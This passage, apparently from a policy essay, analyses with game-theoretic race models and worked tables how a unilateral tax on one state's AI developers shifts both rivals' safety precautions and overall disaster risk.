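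| 0.8 | Rival, by 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

A hostile rival can do more harm when it is close behind than when it is clearly ahead. If the rival has an enmity of 0.9 and the taxed state leads by 0.1, the disaster risk is 89 percent, because the rival is so unwilling to lose that the taxed state has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. If the same rival leads by 0.2, the risk is only 33 percent, because the taxed state doesn't mind losing very much and the rival has less to fear from it.

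In the last column, the taxed state is the one that hates to lose. It was perfectly safe as the leader, but once the tax puts it behind, its pursuit forces its rival to cut corners. This case may be relevant to American officials who compare defeat with enslavement, because the danger after the tax comes from their own side's enmity.

A tax on winnings would work differently from a tax on chips or energy. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the same model to firms that promise to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. Suppose both sides pledge half of the prize, and each regards money spent on those causes as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect as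 an enmity of 0.28, and a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety.

The pledge that Bova and colleagues study takes effect only if every competitor signs. By the same reasoning, if the leader alone gave away half of its winnings, the rival would act as if its enmity were 0.35, and the leader's precautions would rise from 0.6 to 0.86. A government could get a similar result by taxing its developers' eventual profits, as long as the tax did not slow them down and the rival valued what the money was spent on.

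### What if the rival is less careful by nature?

So far the rival has feared disaster as much as the taxed state does, but people who object to one-sided taxes usually assume that it fears disaster less. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by giving each state a payoff of d in a disaster, with a higher d for a state that minds disaster less. They suggest that autocracies may have a higher d than democracies, by analogy with research showing that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. They find that such states make a race more dangerous on average, partly because a democracy takes fewer precautions when an autocratic rival cuts corners.

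A rival that fears disaster less behaves like a more hostile one. If the laggard gets d from a disaster, the limit on the leader's precautions changes from L/e to L(1 − d)/e. With a lead L of 0.3, an enmity e of 0.5 and a d of 0.4, the limit falls from 0.6 to 0.36.

But if a handicap of 0.5 puts that rival ahead by 0.2, the rival chooses precautions of 0.4, as it would if it feared disaster fully, because it still prefers a safe victory to a disaster and has no other use for its spare lead in this model. The tax lowers the risk from 64 to 60 percent.

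That conclusion can fail if each unit of precautions also costs the state k in money or delayed profits. A rival in the lead then takes precautions only if k is less than 1 − d. Otherwise it takes none, however long its lead.

The rival may also be less competent at safety than the taxed state. Suppose its precautions are 80 percent as effective, both states know this, and both have an enmity of 0.5. The rival is less tempted to overtake because its own AI would be less reliable. A taxed state with a lead of 0.3 can therefore take precautions of 0.8 without being overtaken, which leaves a risk of 20 percent. A handicap of 0.5 puts the rival ahead by 0.2, but the taxed state is more tempted to overtake because it distrusts the rival's AI. The rival can take precautions of only 0.33, equivalent to 0.27 after adjusting for their lower effectiveness, and the risk rises to 73 percent.

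The objection is therefore much stronger when the rival is bad at safety than when it is merely less afraid of disaster. People who call a rival reckless seldom say which they mean.

In other models, players with different attitudes take the same care. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), several players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology that they will use against each other. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but the technology less powerful. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if they weigh victory against catastrophe differently. If two states behaved like this, safety would not depend on which one won, and the winner effect would disappear.

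### When a small lead does not settle the race

A handicap of 0.3 makes disaster certain in the example only because the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make the odds of winning depend on the gap in scores. The stronger side's odds are exp(m × gap), where m measures decisiveness. With a gap of 0.1, the stronger side has a 73 percent chance of winning if m = 10 and a 62 percent chance if m = 5.

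Each state now weighs a lower chance of winning against a safer victory. If p is the leader's win probability, and s1 and s2 are the leader's and laggard's precautions, the best responses satisfy

m(1 − p)(s1 − (1 − e)s2) = 1 and m·p(s2 − (1 − e)s1) = 1

as long as neither state is already taking complete precautions. In an even race, both conditions reduce to s = 2/(m·e), so precautions fall towards zero only as the race becomes perfectly decisive. Uneven races require a numerical solution. The table gives the solutions for the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a taxed state that starts 0.3 ahead.

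| Handicap | Taxed state's win probability, m = 10 | Disaster risk, fully decisive race | Disaster risk, m = 10 | Disaster risk, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 40% | 41% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 58% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 60% | 51% | 15% |

The pattern is the same in all three risk columns, but the tax adds much less risk when the race is less decisive. A handicap of 0.2 adds 40 percentage points to the risk when the race is fully decisive, 17 points at m = 10 and about 10 at m = 5.

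At m = 10, the rival takes slightly less care as it catches up, and noticeably more only once it has a lead of its own. Its precautions fall from 0.45 to 0.39 as the taxed state loses most of its lead, recover to 0.40 when the race is even, and reach 0.53 once the rival is ahead by 0.2.

The result about hostile rivals also holds. If the rival's enmity is 0.9 and the taxed state's is 0.3, the risk at m = 10 is 65 percent before the tax, 70 percent with a handicap of 0.2, and 42 percent with a handicap of 0.5.

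Decisiveness probably changes over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain what they had to do, and the United States greatly increased its spending on the bomb. If AI follows the same course, a tax that narrows a state's lead early will harm safety less than one that narrows it near the end.

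Their paper also considers races in which the loser's precautions matter too, for example because both states run dangerous tests. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the two sides' precautions. The larger the loser's weight, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less of it. A taxed state that has fallen behind would then remain a source of danger itself. (Even when only the winner matters, a state that has fallen far behind may not accept defeat, and laggards gamble in some cases in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.)

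### If the rival cannot see how much the tax has done

A rival cannot respond to a longer lead that it doesn't know about. It can read the other country's tax law, but it may not know how the tax affects the capability of a secret project.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved their model for teams that know their own capability but not anyone else's. With two teams, each chooses precautions equal to its capability divided by 1 plus its enmity, up to 1. Suppose the taxed state has a capability of 1.2, its rival has 0.9, and both have an enmity of 0.5. The taxed state chooses precautions of 0.8 and the rival chooses 0.6. The taxed state wins, with a disaster risk of 20 percent.

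If a tax weakens one state without its rival knowing, the rival takes the same care as before. With a handicap of 0.2, the taxed state lowers its precautions to 0.67 and still wins, and the risk is 33 percent instead of the 80 percent that the same handicap produced when everything was visible. With a handicap of 0.5, the rival wins with its precautions unchanged at 0.6, so the risk is 40 percent instead of 60 percent.

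If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose the same precautions. A hidden handicap then changes who wins but not the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this situation, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, averaged over many possible pairs of capabilities, public knowledge of capabilities was less dangerous than private knowledge unless the race was very decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, the ranking switched at a decisiveness of m = 6. Public knowledge makes a race safer when the two states are far apart, because the weaker one, knowing this, has little reason to cut corners, but it makes the race more dangerous when they are close.

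They give a Cold War example of each. In 1957, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was public proof of what the Soviets could do. The Americans were close behind. They gave their own satellite programme a higher priority and launched a satellite within four months.

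A rival that overlooked the effect of a tax could make the same mistake as the Air Force and race against a threat that had already shrunk. A government whose tax had left it well behind would therefore have a reason to let the rival verify that it was behind. If the tax had only made the two sides level, and the race was decisive, letting the rival verify that would be dangerous.

### Slower by tax or slower by choice

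A tax reduces a state's capability and leaves the state free to respond by taking fewer precautions. A state could instead commit to taking more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. It mainly compares industries with more or fewer firms, and firms with more or less to spend, rather than a leader with a laggard.

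According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work, one of their results is that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too.

Commitment has a similar effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, although it can lower the committed state's payoff. If a leader that is 0.3 ahead binds itself to complete precautions, a laggard with an enmity of 0.5 can and will win by taking precautions of just under 0.7. The laggard's precautions more than double and the disaster risk falls from 40 to about 30 percent, but the leader's payoff drops from 0.6 to 0.35. If the laggard makes the commitment instead, the leader can take complete precautions and still win. The risk then falls to zero, and the laggard's payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

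A handicap of 0.2 on the same leader, without any commitment, raised the risk to 80 percent because the taxed leader was still trying to win and cut its precautions to do so.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are racing. When few are racing, extra resources can improve safety because firms have more to spend on both safety and speed. A race between two states has about as few racers as possible, so a tax that simply left both with less to spend might make AGI more dangerous, even while delaying it.

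## Can the state that falls behind become the reckless one?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead buys safety because a laggard that can't overtake gains nothing by cutting corners. A real laggard might still have a chance. It could rush out whatever it has and hope that this works before the leader finishes something better. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* allows for such a gamble. (It has circulated as a preliminary working paper since 2022, and researchers still cited that version in 2026.)

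### Wait or deploy

Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, and both states can see both levels. They choose at the same time whether to wait or to deploy the technology, which means building a version of it and using it to seek a decisive advantage. Deployment can succeed, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster.

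A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer fail or cause a disaster, so the first state to reach it wins. A state at level 2 can deploy either the most capable version it knows how to build or a less capable one that it understands better. President Eisenhower faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. He gave American commanders in Europe the authority to use them against a Soviet invasion, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war by accident.

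A state at level 1 can build only one version, so it has to wait or deploy at the limit of its knowledge. In this model, the state that falls behind is dangerous because it has no safer version to fall back on.

Deploying the most capable version carries a full-deployment risk of disaster, δ0. Deploying a version one step below it carries a smaller partial-deployment risk, δ1. If both states deploy, the more capable version goes first, and the other goes only if the first fails harmlessly. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster gives both states −1. Each payoff is one lower than in the Armstrong model.

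### When the laggard gambles

Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys, it has a probability w of winning, which improves its payoff by e, and a probability δ0 of causing a disaster, which worsens it by 1 − e. The gamble is worthwhile if

e·w > (1 − e)·δ0, which simplifies to e·h > δ0

where h = w + δ0 is the chance that the attempt ends the race one way or the other. A laggard is therefore more likely to gamble if it hates losing and if its technology is effective.

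When both states are at level 2, by contrast, each expects to win about half the time, so it would lose only about e/2 by waiting. Each also has a safer version available, and the same reasoning gives e·h > 2δ1 as a condition for deploying it.

The formal result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* follows the same pattern. If e·h is no more than 2δ1, neither state deploys before one of them has mastered the technology, and the disaster risk is zero. Between 2δ1 and a higher threshold, the laggard waits and a tie is riskier than a gap. Above that threshold, the laggard gambles and a gap is riskier than a tie. (By the reasoning above, the higher threshold is close to δ0 when progress is slow.) The researchers proved this pattern for cases where the partial-deployment risk is low, the full-deployment risk is intermediate, and progress is either slow enough or fast enough. They found a similar pattern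 numerically for many other values.

One of their charts uses a full-deployment risk of 11 percent, a partial-deployment risk of 1 percent and a 1 percent chance of progress per round. Suppose also that h is 14 percent. Each attempt by the laggard then has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a level-2 state deploys its safer version, it has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Solving the model with these values gives results that the paper does not report itself:

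| Position | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, enmity 0.5 (laggard waits) | 90.7% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Gap, enmity 0.9 (laggard gambles) | 47.9% | 11.4% | 40.7% |
| Tie at level 2, either enmity | 46.6% each | – | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard gambles even though each attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. Gambling raises its chance of winning from 2.5 to 11.4 percent, and it considers a disaster only slightly worse than the defeat it otherwise expects. If it catches up, it switches to the safer version, and the disaster risk falls from 41 to 7 percent.

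At an enmity of 0.5, a gap between the states is only slightly safer than a tie. The difference is larger when progress is fast enough to make waiting attractive. In another chart, enmity is 0.3, the chance of progress per round is 25 percent, h is 50 percent, and the risk is 5 percent for partial deployment and 22 percent for full deployment. Both states wait while one is behind, and the disaster risk is 3.7 percent. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the safer version and the disaster risk is 8.7 percent.

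The researchers found similar results with more than two racers and with disasters that harm only the state that causes them. When a disaster harms everyone, the leader has another reason to deploy early, because winning stops the laggard from gambling again. These figures are all for the least risky equilibrium, so states that failed to coordinate on it could do worse.

### Where a one-sided tax would leave the two states

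*Safety Not Guaranteed* does not include a tax. The natural way to add one is to lower the taxed state's chance of progress per round. The published results do not cover this case directly, because both states in the model progress at the same rate and the researchers consider only symmetric strategies, in which both states would behave the same way in the same position. But the results show how dangerous each position is, so they can help predict the effect of a tax that moves the states from one position to another.

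If the leader's rival has an enmity of 0.9 and the other values are those in the table, taxing the leader reduces the disaster risk from 41 to 7 percent by letting the rival catch up. The taxed state's chance of winning falls by only about one percentage point. Opponents of the tax predict the opposite, but the risk falls because the hostile rival was already dangerous when it was behind.

But the rival has to catch up before it gambles. In this example, gambling ends the race after about four rounds on average, while moving up a level takes an average of 100 rounds. If the leader's progress slows by half once the gap has opened, the disaster risk hardly changes, rising from 40.7 to 41.3 percent. The tax would need to come early enough for both states to reach level 2 at about the same time.

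A tax on the leader is more harmful when the rival is less hostile. In the example with an enmity of 0.3, the disaster risk rises from 3.7 to 8.7 percent if the rival catches up. It can rise even before then. If the tax halves the leader's chance of progress from 25 to 12.5 percent per round, and each state then chooses its own best response, the leader stops waiting and deploys its safer version straight away. The disaster risk rises to 8.9 percent. The leader's chance of winning also rises, from 77 to 83 percent, because it no longer gives its rival time to catch up. It is still worse off, since the higher disaster risk outweighs the better odds of winning. (The leader was almost indifferent between waiting and deploying before the tax, so a much smaller tax could have had a similar effect.)

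A tax is probably most dangerous for the state that imposes it when it moves that state from a tie to slightly behind. With an enmity of 0.9 and the values in the table, the disaster risk rises from 7 to 41 percent. The taxed state rushes out technology it barely understands, while its supposedly careless rival deploys a safer version. A government that taxes its own developers presumably does not see second place as close to a catastrophe, but its successor might, and would inherit the lag.

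A heavier tax could push the taxed state out of contention. Suppose h falls from 14 to 12 percent, so that each of the laggard's attempts has only a 1 percent chance of winning but still has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. Even with an enmity of 0.9, the laggard then prefers to wait, and the overall disaster risk is about 8 percent. Its chance of winning is about 3 percent. (In the model, h also applies to the leader's safer version, so this calculation makes both less effective.)

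A state that falls further behind may not show such restraint. In a version of the model where even the highest level of knowledge is not completely safe, a large gap is the most dangerous position if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is effective. The laggard gives up when its technology is unlikely to win, and a state several steps behind may still have technology that could win.

All of this assumes that a less advanced state can cause a disaster by deploying early. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume otherwise in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two competing AI firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, disaster risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm's capability has outrun safety research, so the follower can race as fast as it likes without adding to the risk until it takes the lead. In one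 equilibrium, the follower does this while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. If AI works like this, a tax that puts a state slightly behind doesn't make that state dangerous.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who acted as companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who had advanced further at the end won a prize. However, Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings from the task in a setback.

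Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

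The evidence for this is fairly weak. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a lead was associated with slightly higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

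The opponent's previous move predicted players' choices more reliably, because players tended to respond to Unsafe choices with Unsafe choices. If states behave similarly, a taxed state that began cutting corners to catch up might lead its untaxed rival to do the same. But a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who suffered it, so players never had to consider taking a risk that could also ruin their opponent.

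### Safer technology can make states bolder

To offset any danger its tax creates, a government might spend the revenue on safety research and publish the results for both sides to use. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this shared research can make a disaster more likely through risk compensation, which means taking more risks because an activity has become safer.

In the example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable versions if the full-deployment risk is below about 17 percent. Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits and the leader deploys its safer version, but both still deploy their most capable versions if the laggard catches up. Above about 20 percent, both wait while one is ahead and deploy their safer versions if they draw level. The leader becomes more patient because it expects a tie to be less dangerous.

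Solving the model for one value in each range, starting from a gap, gives the following:

| Full-deployment risk | What the states do during the gap | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both deploy their most capable versions | 17% |
| 18% | Laggard waits, leader deploys its safer version | 9% |
| 22% | Both wait | 4% |

Safety research that reduced the full-deployment risk from 22 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall disaster risk from 4 to 17 percent. Each deployment of the most capable version would be safer, but the states would start deploying versions they had previously considered too dangerous. Further research would help, but in this example it could not bring the overall risk back down to 4 percent. Even if the most capable version became as safe as the less capable one, with a risk of 5 percent, the overall risk would still be slightly above 5 percent.

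The researchers suggest that making a less powerful version safer may sometimes be better, so that states choose it over a more powerful one. But making it safer can also backfire if both states would otherwise wait. If the partial-deployment risk in the 22 percent row were 8 percent instead of 5 percent, neither state would deploy anything until one had mastered the technology, and the overall disaster risk would be zero. Research that lowered the risk from 8 to 5 percent would give them a reason to deploy early if they drew level.

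It is unclear how common such reversals would be. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model with Trager, describes a complete reversal as "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it depends on restrictive assumptions. More often, risk compensation removes part of the benefit of safety research, as it does with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, although competition can remove all of it. The group's model also suggests that large safety improvements are more reliable than small ones. Once developers are building the most powerful systems they practically can, they have little room to take more risks in response to safer technology.

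Tax-funded safety research is therefore more likely to help when the two states are already reckless. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.9, the laggard is deploying the only version it has, so making that version safer cannot lead it to deploy anything riskier. Reducing the full-deployment risk from 11 to 9 percent lowers the overall disaster risk from 41 to 34 percent.

A leading government could also share some of its technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. *The IAEA Solution* models this bargain and shows that both sides can have an incentive to keep it without anyone enforcing it. When the rewards of technological dominance are high, however, whether the bargain can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two sides, which a one-sided tax would change.

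## How does dearer compute on one side change what both sides spend on safety?

In the models discussed so far, a tax slows a state down or lowers its capability, and the state then decides how careful to be. A real tax on developers would raise the price of compute, and they would have to decide what to buy less of. Jensen and colleagues model that decision as a split of compute between safety and performance, and the rival can change its own split in response.

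### What the compute buys

If a state uses Xp units of compute for performance and Xs units for safety, it gets

p = B·Xp^β and s = A·Xs^α / p^θ

Here p is the state's performance and s is its odds of not causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance that nothing goes wrong. B and A measure how productive the state is at each kind of research, and the exponents β and α measure how quickly the results grow with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, four times the compute produces twice the performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because experiments show that the performance of neural networks tends to follow such a power law, though there is much less evidence that safety does.

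The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance increases. At θ = 0, a powerful system is as easy to make safe as a weak one. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the state spends more compute on safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes a system safer.

Each state's probability of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, unless there is a disaster, in which case both get −d. Here d is the loss from a disaster, whereas in the earlier arithmetic it was a probability. Each state also pays r per unit of compute, and a one-sided tax raises r for only one of them.

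In the base case, where either state can cause a disaster, the probability of a safe outcome is

s1/(1 + s1) × s2/(1 + s2)

If only the winner can cause one, it is the average of the two fractions, weighted by each state's chance of winning.

Either way, the states spend too little on safety, even by their own standards. Jensen explains why in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a post that builds up the model step by step. Safety benefits both sides equally, whichever side provides it, whereas performance benefits one side at the other's expense. In a version of the model where θ is zero, making performance research more productive raises performance but doesn't improve safety. Neither side moves any compute to safety, because that would help its rival win.

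### When both states pay more

If the two states are identical and pay the same price for compute, a rise in that price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β. This holds for both ways of adding up the danger.

To see why, combine the two production functions:

s = (A/B^θ) × Xs^α / Xp^(θβ)

Suppose more expensive compute leads a state to halve both the compute it spends on safety (Xs) and the compute it spends on performance (Xp). Halving Xs makes its system less safe, but halving Xp makes the system less capable, and so easier to make safe. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds of safety fall by 16 percent if θ = 0.5, stay the same if θ = 1, and rise by 19 percent if θ = 1.5.

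The threshold stays the same even if the states cut the two uses of compute in different proportions. At θ = α/β, safety depends only on the ratio between the two uses, and identical states have no reason to change that ratio when the price changes.

This result also applies to a small tax on one state. If the states start out identical, raising one state's price slightly affects overall safety about half as much as raising both. A small tax on either state therefore reduces the disaster risk if θ is above α/β and increases it if θ is below it.

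The answer depends on how quickly safety becomes harder to achieve as AI performance improves, which nobody has measured. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. They take this as a possible sign that safety can keep pace with performance, in which case cheaper compute would help. But a chatbot that declines harmful requests is not necessarily safe for a state to use to take control of the future, and these two kinds of safety may become harder to achieve at very different rates.

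### When only one state pays more

Jensen and colleagues focus on subsidies when they consider larger changes in one state's price. The table shows results from their equations for taxes as well. It uses the illustrative values α = β = 0.5, A = 20, B = 1 and d = 1, so a state loses as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. Either state can cause a disaster.

| Taxed state's price | Rival's price | Disaster risk, θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
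|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27.6% | 18.4% | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 31.0% | 19.2% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 35.2% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 6.9% |

(Only comparisons within a column mean anything. Performance happens to be below 1 in these units, so a higher θ makes safety easier from the start.)

The taxed state's chance of winning falls to about 42 percent when the price of its compute doubles and to about 34 percent when the price quadruples. The chance falls less than in the simple Tullock contest because performance grows only with the square root of compute.

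At θ = 0.5, the tax makes the taxed state more likely to cause a disaster and its rival less likely. When the price of compute quadruples for the taxed state, it buys less than a quarter as much as before. It puts 53 percent of that compute into safety, up from 45 percent, but this doesn't make up for the smaller total, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from 9.6 to 12.0 percent. The rival cuts its compute for performance by a fifth and spends slightly more on safety, and its chance of causing a disaster falls from 9.6 to 9.1 percent.

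The rival becomes more careful for two reasons. As in the Tullock contest, it gains less from extra effort once it is ahead. It is also more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose from a disaster. But its extra care does not make up for the safety lost in the taxed country.

At θ = 1.5, both states become safer. The taxed state cuts its compute for safety by about four fifths, but its performance also halves. A system with half the performance is 2.8 times as easy to make safe at this θ, so the taxed state's chance of causing a disaster falls from 4.0 to 3.3 percent. The rival's chance falls to 3.6 percent.

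The tax does the most harm when performance doesn't affect safety (θ = 0). When the price the taxed state pays for compute quadruples, its chance of causing a disaster rises from 15 to 24 percent, while the rival's barely changes. The taxed state's risk rises because it can no longer afford the same safety research but races anyway.

The pattern is similar when only the winner can cause a disaster. Doubling the taxed state's compute price raises the overall risk from 10.9 to 11.4 percent at θ = 0.5 and lowers it from 4.9 to 4.6 percent at θ = 1.5. Neither change includes a winner effect, because the two states were equally careful before the tax. At θ = 0.5, the taxed state's chance of causing a disaster if it wins rises to 12.9 percent, and the rival's falls to 10.3 percent.

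### Why taxing one state is not like subsidising the other

A tax that doubles one state's price and a subsidy that halves its rival's both leave the taxed or unsubsidised state paying twice as much as the other. They have almost the same effect on who wins, but their effects on safety can be opposite:

| First state's price | Second state's price | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
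| 1 | 1 | 27.6% | 18.4% | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 31.0% | 19.2% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25.1% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

Doubling the first state's price is equivalent to halving the second state's price and then doubling both. The last two rows therefore have the same price ratio, but both prices are twice as high in the row with the tax. Raising both prices in proportion makes the race safer when θ is above α/β and more dangerous when θ is below it. At θ = 1, which equals α/β in this example, the price level doesn't matter, so the tax and the subsidy have the same effect.

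The best-known result in Jensen and colleagues' paper is about subsidies. They found that if one racer gets compute cheaply enough, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 1. Its competitors can barely compete, so it can spend its compute on safety instead of performance.

A small subsidy can do the reverse. In the paper's example, cutting one racer's price makes disaster more likely at first, unless θ is low, and safety improves only once the price is much lower. With the values in the table and θ = 1.5, cutting the price to one half or one quarter of its original level gives a risk of 8.2 percent, slightly higher than with no subsidy. At one twentieth, the risk is 7.5 percent, which is lower than with no subsidy but still far from zero.

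At θ = 0, however, if either state can cause a disaster, the state without a subsidy remains dangerous even when it has no chance of winning, because slowing down doesn't make its system any safer. With the values in the table, the risk of disaster would be about 16 percent even if the other state's compute were free. This danger disappears if only the winner can cause a disaster.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's own summary of the paper, says that safety can be especially poor when one side has only a small advantage, because the other side may then give up safety to catch up. An overwhelming advantage is safer. But a heavy tax also makes the taxed state poorer, which a subsidy to its rival doesn't do, so these results don't show that a government should tax its developers either very lightly or so heavily that they drop out of the race. At θ = 0.5, the risk is still rising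 when the taxed state's compute price has quadrupled. At ten times the price, the taxed state would do better to build nothing, and the calculation no longer holds because the model isn't designed for racers that quit.

### If the taxed state is ahead

The states in those tables were equal before the tax. Jensen and colleagues also consider a racer that is more productive at performance research (a higher B) and ask whether subsidising that racer or its competitor is safer.

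When only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the more productive racer if θ is above −1, that is, unless performance makes safety much easier. When either racer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the less productive one if θ is low and the more productive one if θ is high enough.

The effect of widening the gap between the racers depends on θ. When θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap pushes the weaker one to skimp on it. When θ is high, neither wants to spend much on safety. A wider gap then eases the pressure on the stronger racer to skimp, and the weaker one would skimp anyway. In the paper's example, one racer is twice as productive as the other and a subsidy halves the price of compute. Subsidizing the stronger racer is then the best option when θ is moderately high, and subsidizing neither is best when θ is higher still.

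These results suggest that a tax on the leader is usually worse than a tax on the laggard, but they don't show whether either is better than no tax. Solving the model at θ = 1 separates the effect of the gap from the effect of the price level. If the leader is twice as productive as the laggard and the other values are unchanged, the leader has a 62 percent chance of winning and the disaster risk is 13.8 percent. Doubling the laggard's price lowers the risk to 13.2 percent, while doubling the leader's raises it to 14.2 percent.

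The risk reaches about 14.3 percent when the leader's price quadruples, which makes the race nearly even. The risk then falls as the former leader drops behind, to 13.6 percent when the former leader pays 16 times as much as the laggard. Armstrong and colleagues' model produced the same rise and fall, but with changes of tens of percentage points rather than less than one. Much of that difference comes from the less decisive share rule used here.

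### If the rival thinks safety is easy

Suppose the taxed state is the more careful one, as the objection assumes. The other state may be less careful because it underestimates how hard safety is or because it worries less about a disaster, and the reason matters a lot in this model.

Jensen and colleagues represent the underestimate as a mistaken belief about A, the productivity of safety research. In their example, A is 10. One racer knows this, the other believes A is higher, and each knows what the other believes. The mistaken racer spends too little on safety, and its actual odds against a disaster are lower than it intended by the same factor by which it overestimates A. If it believes safety research is ten times as productive as it is and aims for odds of 30 to 1 against a disaster, it gets odds of 3 to 1. It thinks the risk is about 3 percent, but the true risk is 25 percent.

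When only the winner can cause a disaster and the racers' beliefs about safety differ enough, it is always safer to subsidise the more pessimistic racer. A racer that considers safety trivially easy will spend almost nothing on it however the race is going, so reducing the risk depends mainly on stopping that racer from winning. This is the closest the paper comes to supporting the objection, because a state with such a complacent rival would have good reason not to give up the lead.

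When the racers' beliefs differ less, subsidizing the more optimistic one can be safer. That racer still responds to competition, so an advantage may lead it to spend more on safety, while the other is less inclined to cut its safety spending when it falls behind. If either racer can cause a disaster, the result for large differences no longer holds, because a complacent racer can still cause one when it loses.

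### If the rival worries less about disaster

In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues look at two racers that agree about how safety works, but one considers a disaster twice as bad as the other does (its d is twice as high). Counterintuitively, for many parameter values, it is safer to subsidise the racer with the lower d.

The less worried racer responds more strongly to competition. If its more careful opponent gets a subsidy, the less worried racer cuts safety to keep up, and the opponent may not be able to add enough safety to compensate. If the less worried racer gets the subsidy instead, it can race a little less hard. The careful racer is now behind, but it doesn't give up much safety to catch up because it is too worried about a disaster.

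Jensen applies this to taxes in *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, where one of two racers is more careful (has a higher d) and the price of compute rises for one of them. Raising either racer's price makes a safe outcome less likely when α, β and θ are all 0.5, but more likely when θ is 1.5. In both cases, if one racer has to pay more, a safe outcome is more likely when it is the careful one.

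For a rough idea of the size of the effect, suppose the careful state has a d of 2 and its rival a d of 1, with θ = 0.5 and the other values as in the tables. The disaster risk is 16.8 percent without a tax, 17.3 percent if a tax doubles the careful state's price, and 17.8 percent if it doubles the rival's. Taxing the careful state raises its own chance of causing a disaster from 8.0 to 8.9 percent and lowers the rival's from 9.6 to 9.3 percent. Taxing the rival raises the rival's chance from 9.6 to 10.8 percent.

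This result weakens the objection that taxing the careful state is especially dangerous, but it doesn't show that the tax would help. It compares taxing one state with taxing the other. A government can tax only its own developers, so the relevant alternative is usually no tax, and at θ = 0.5 no tax is safer than taxing either state.

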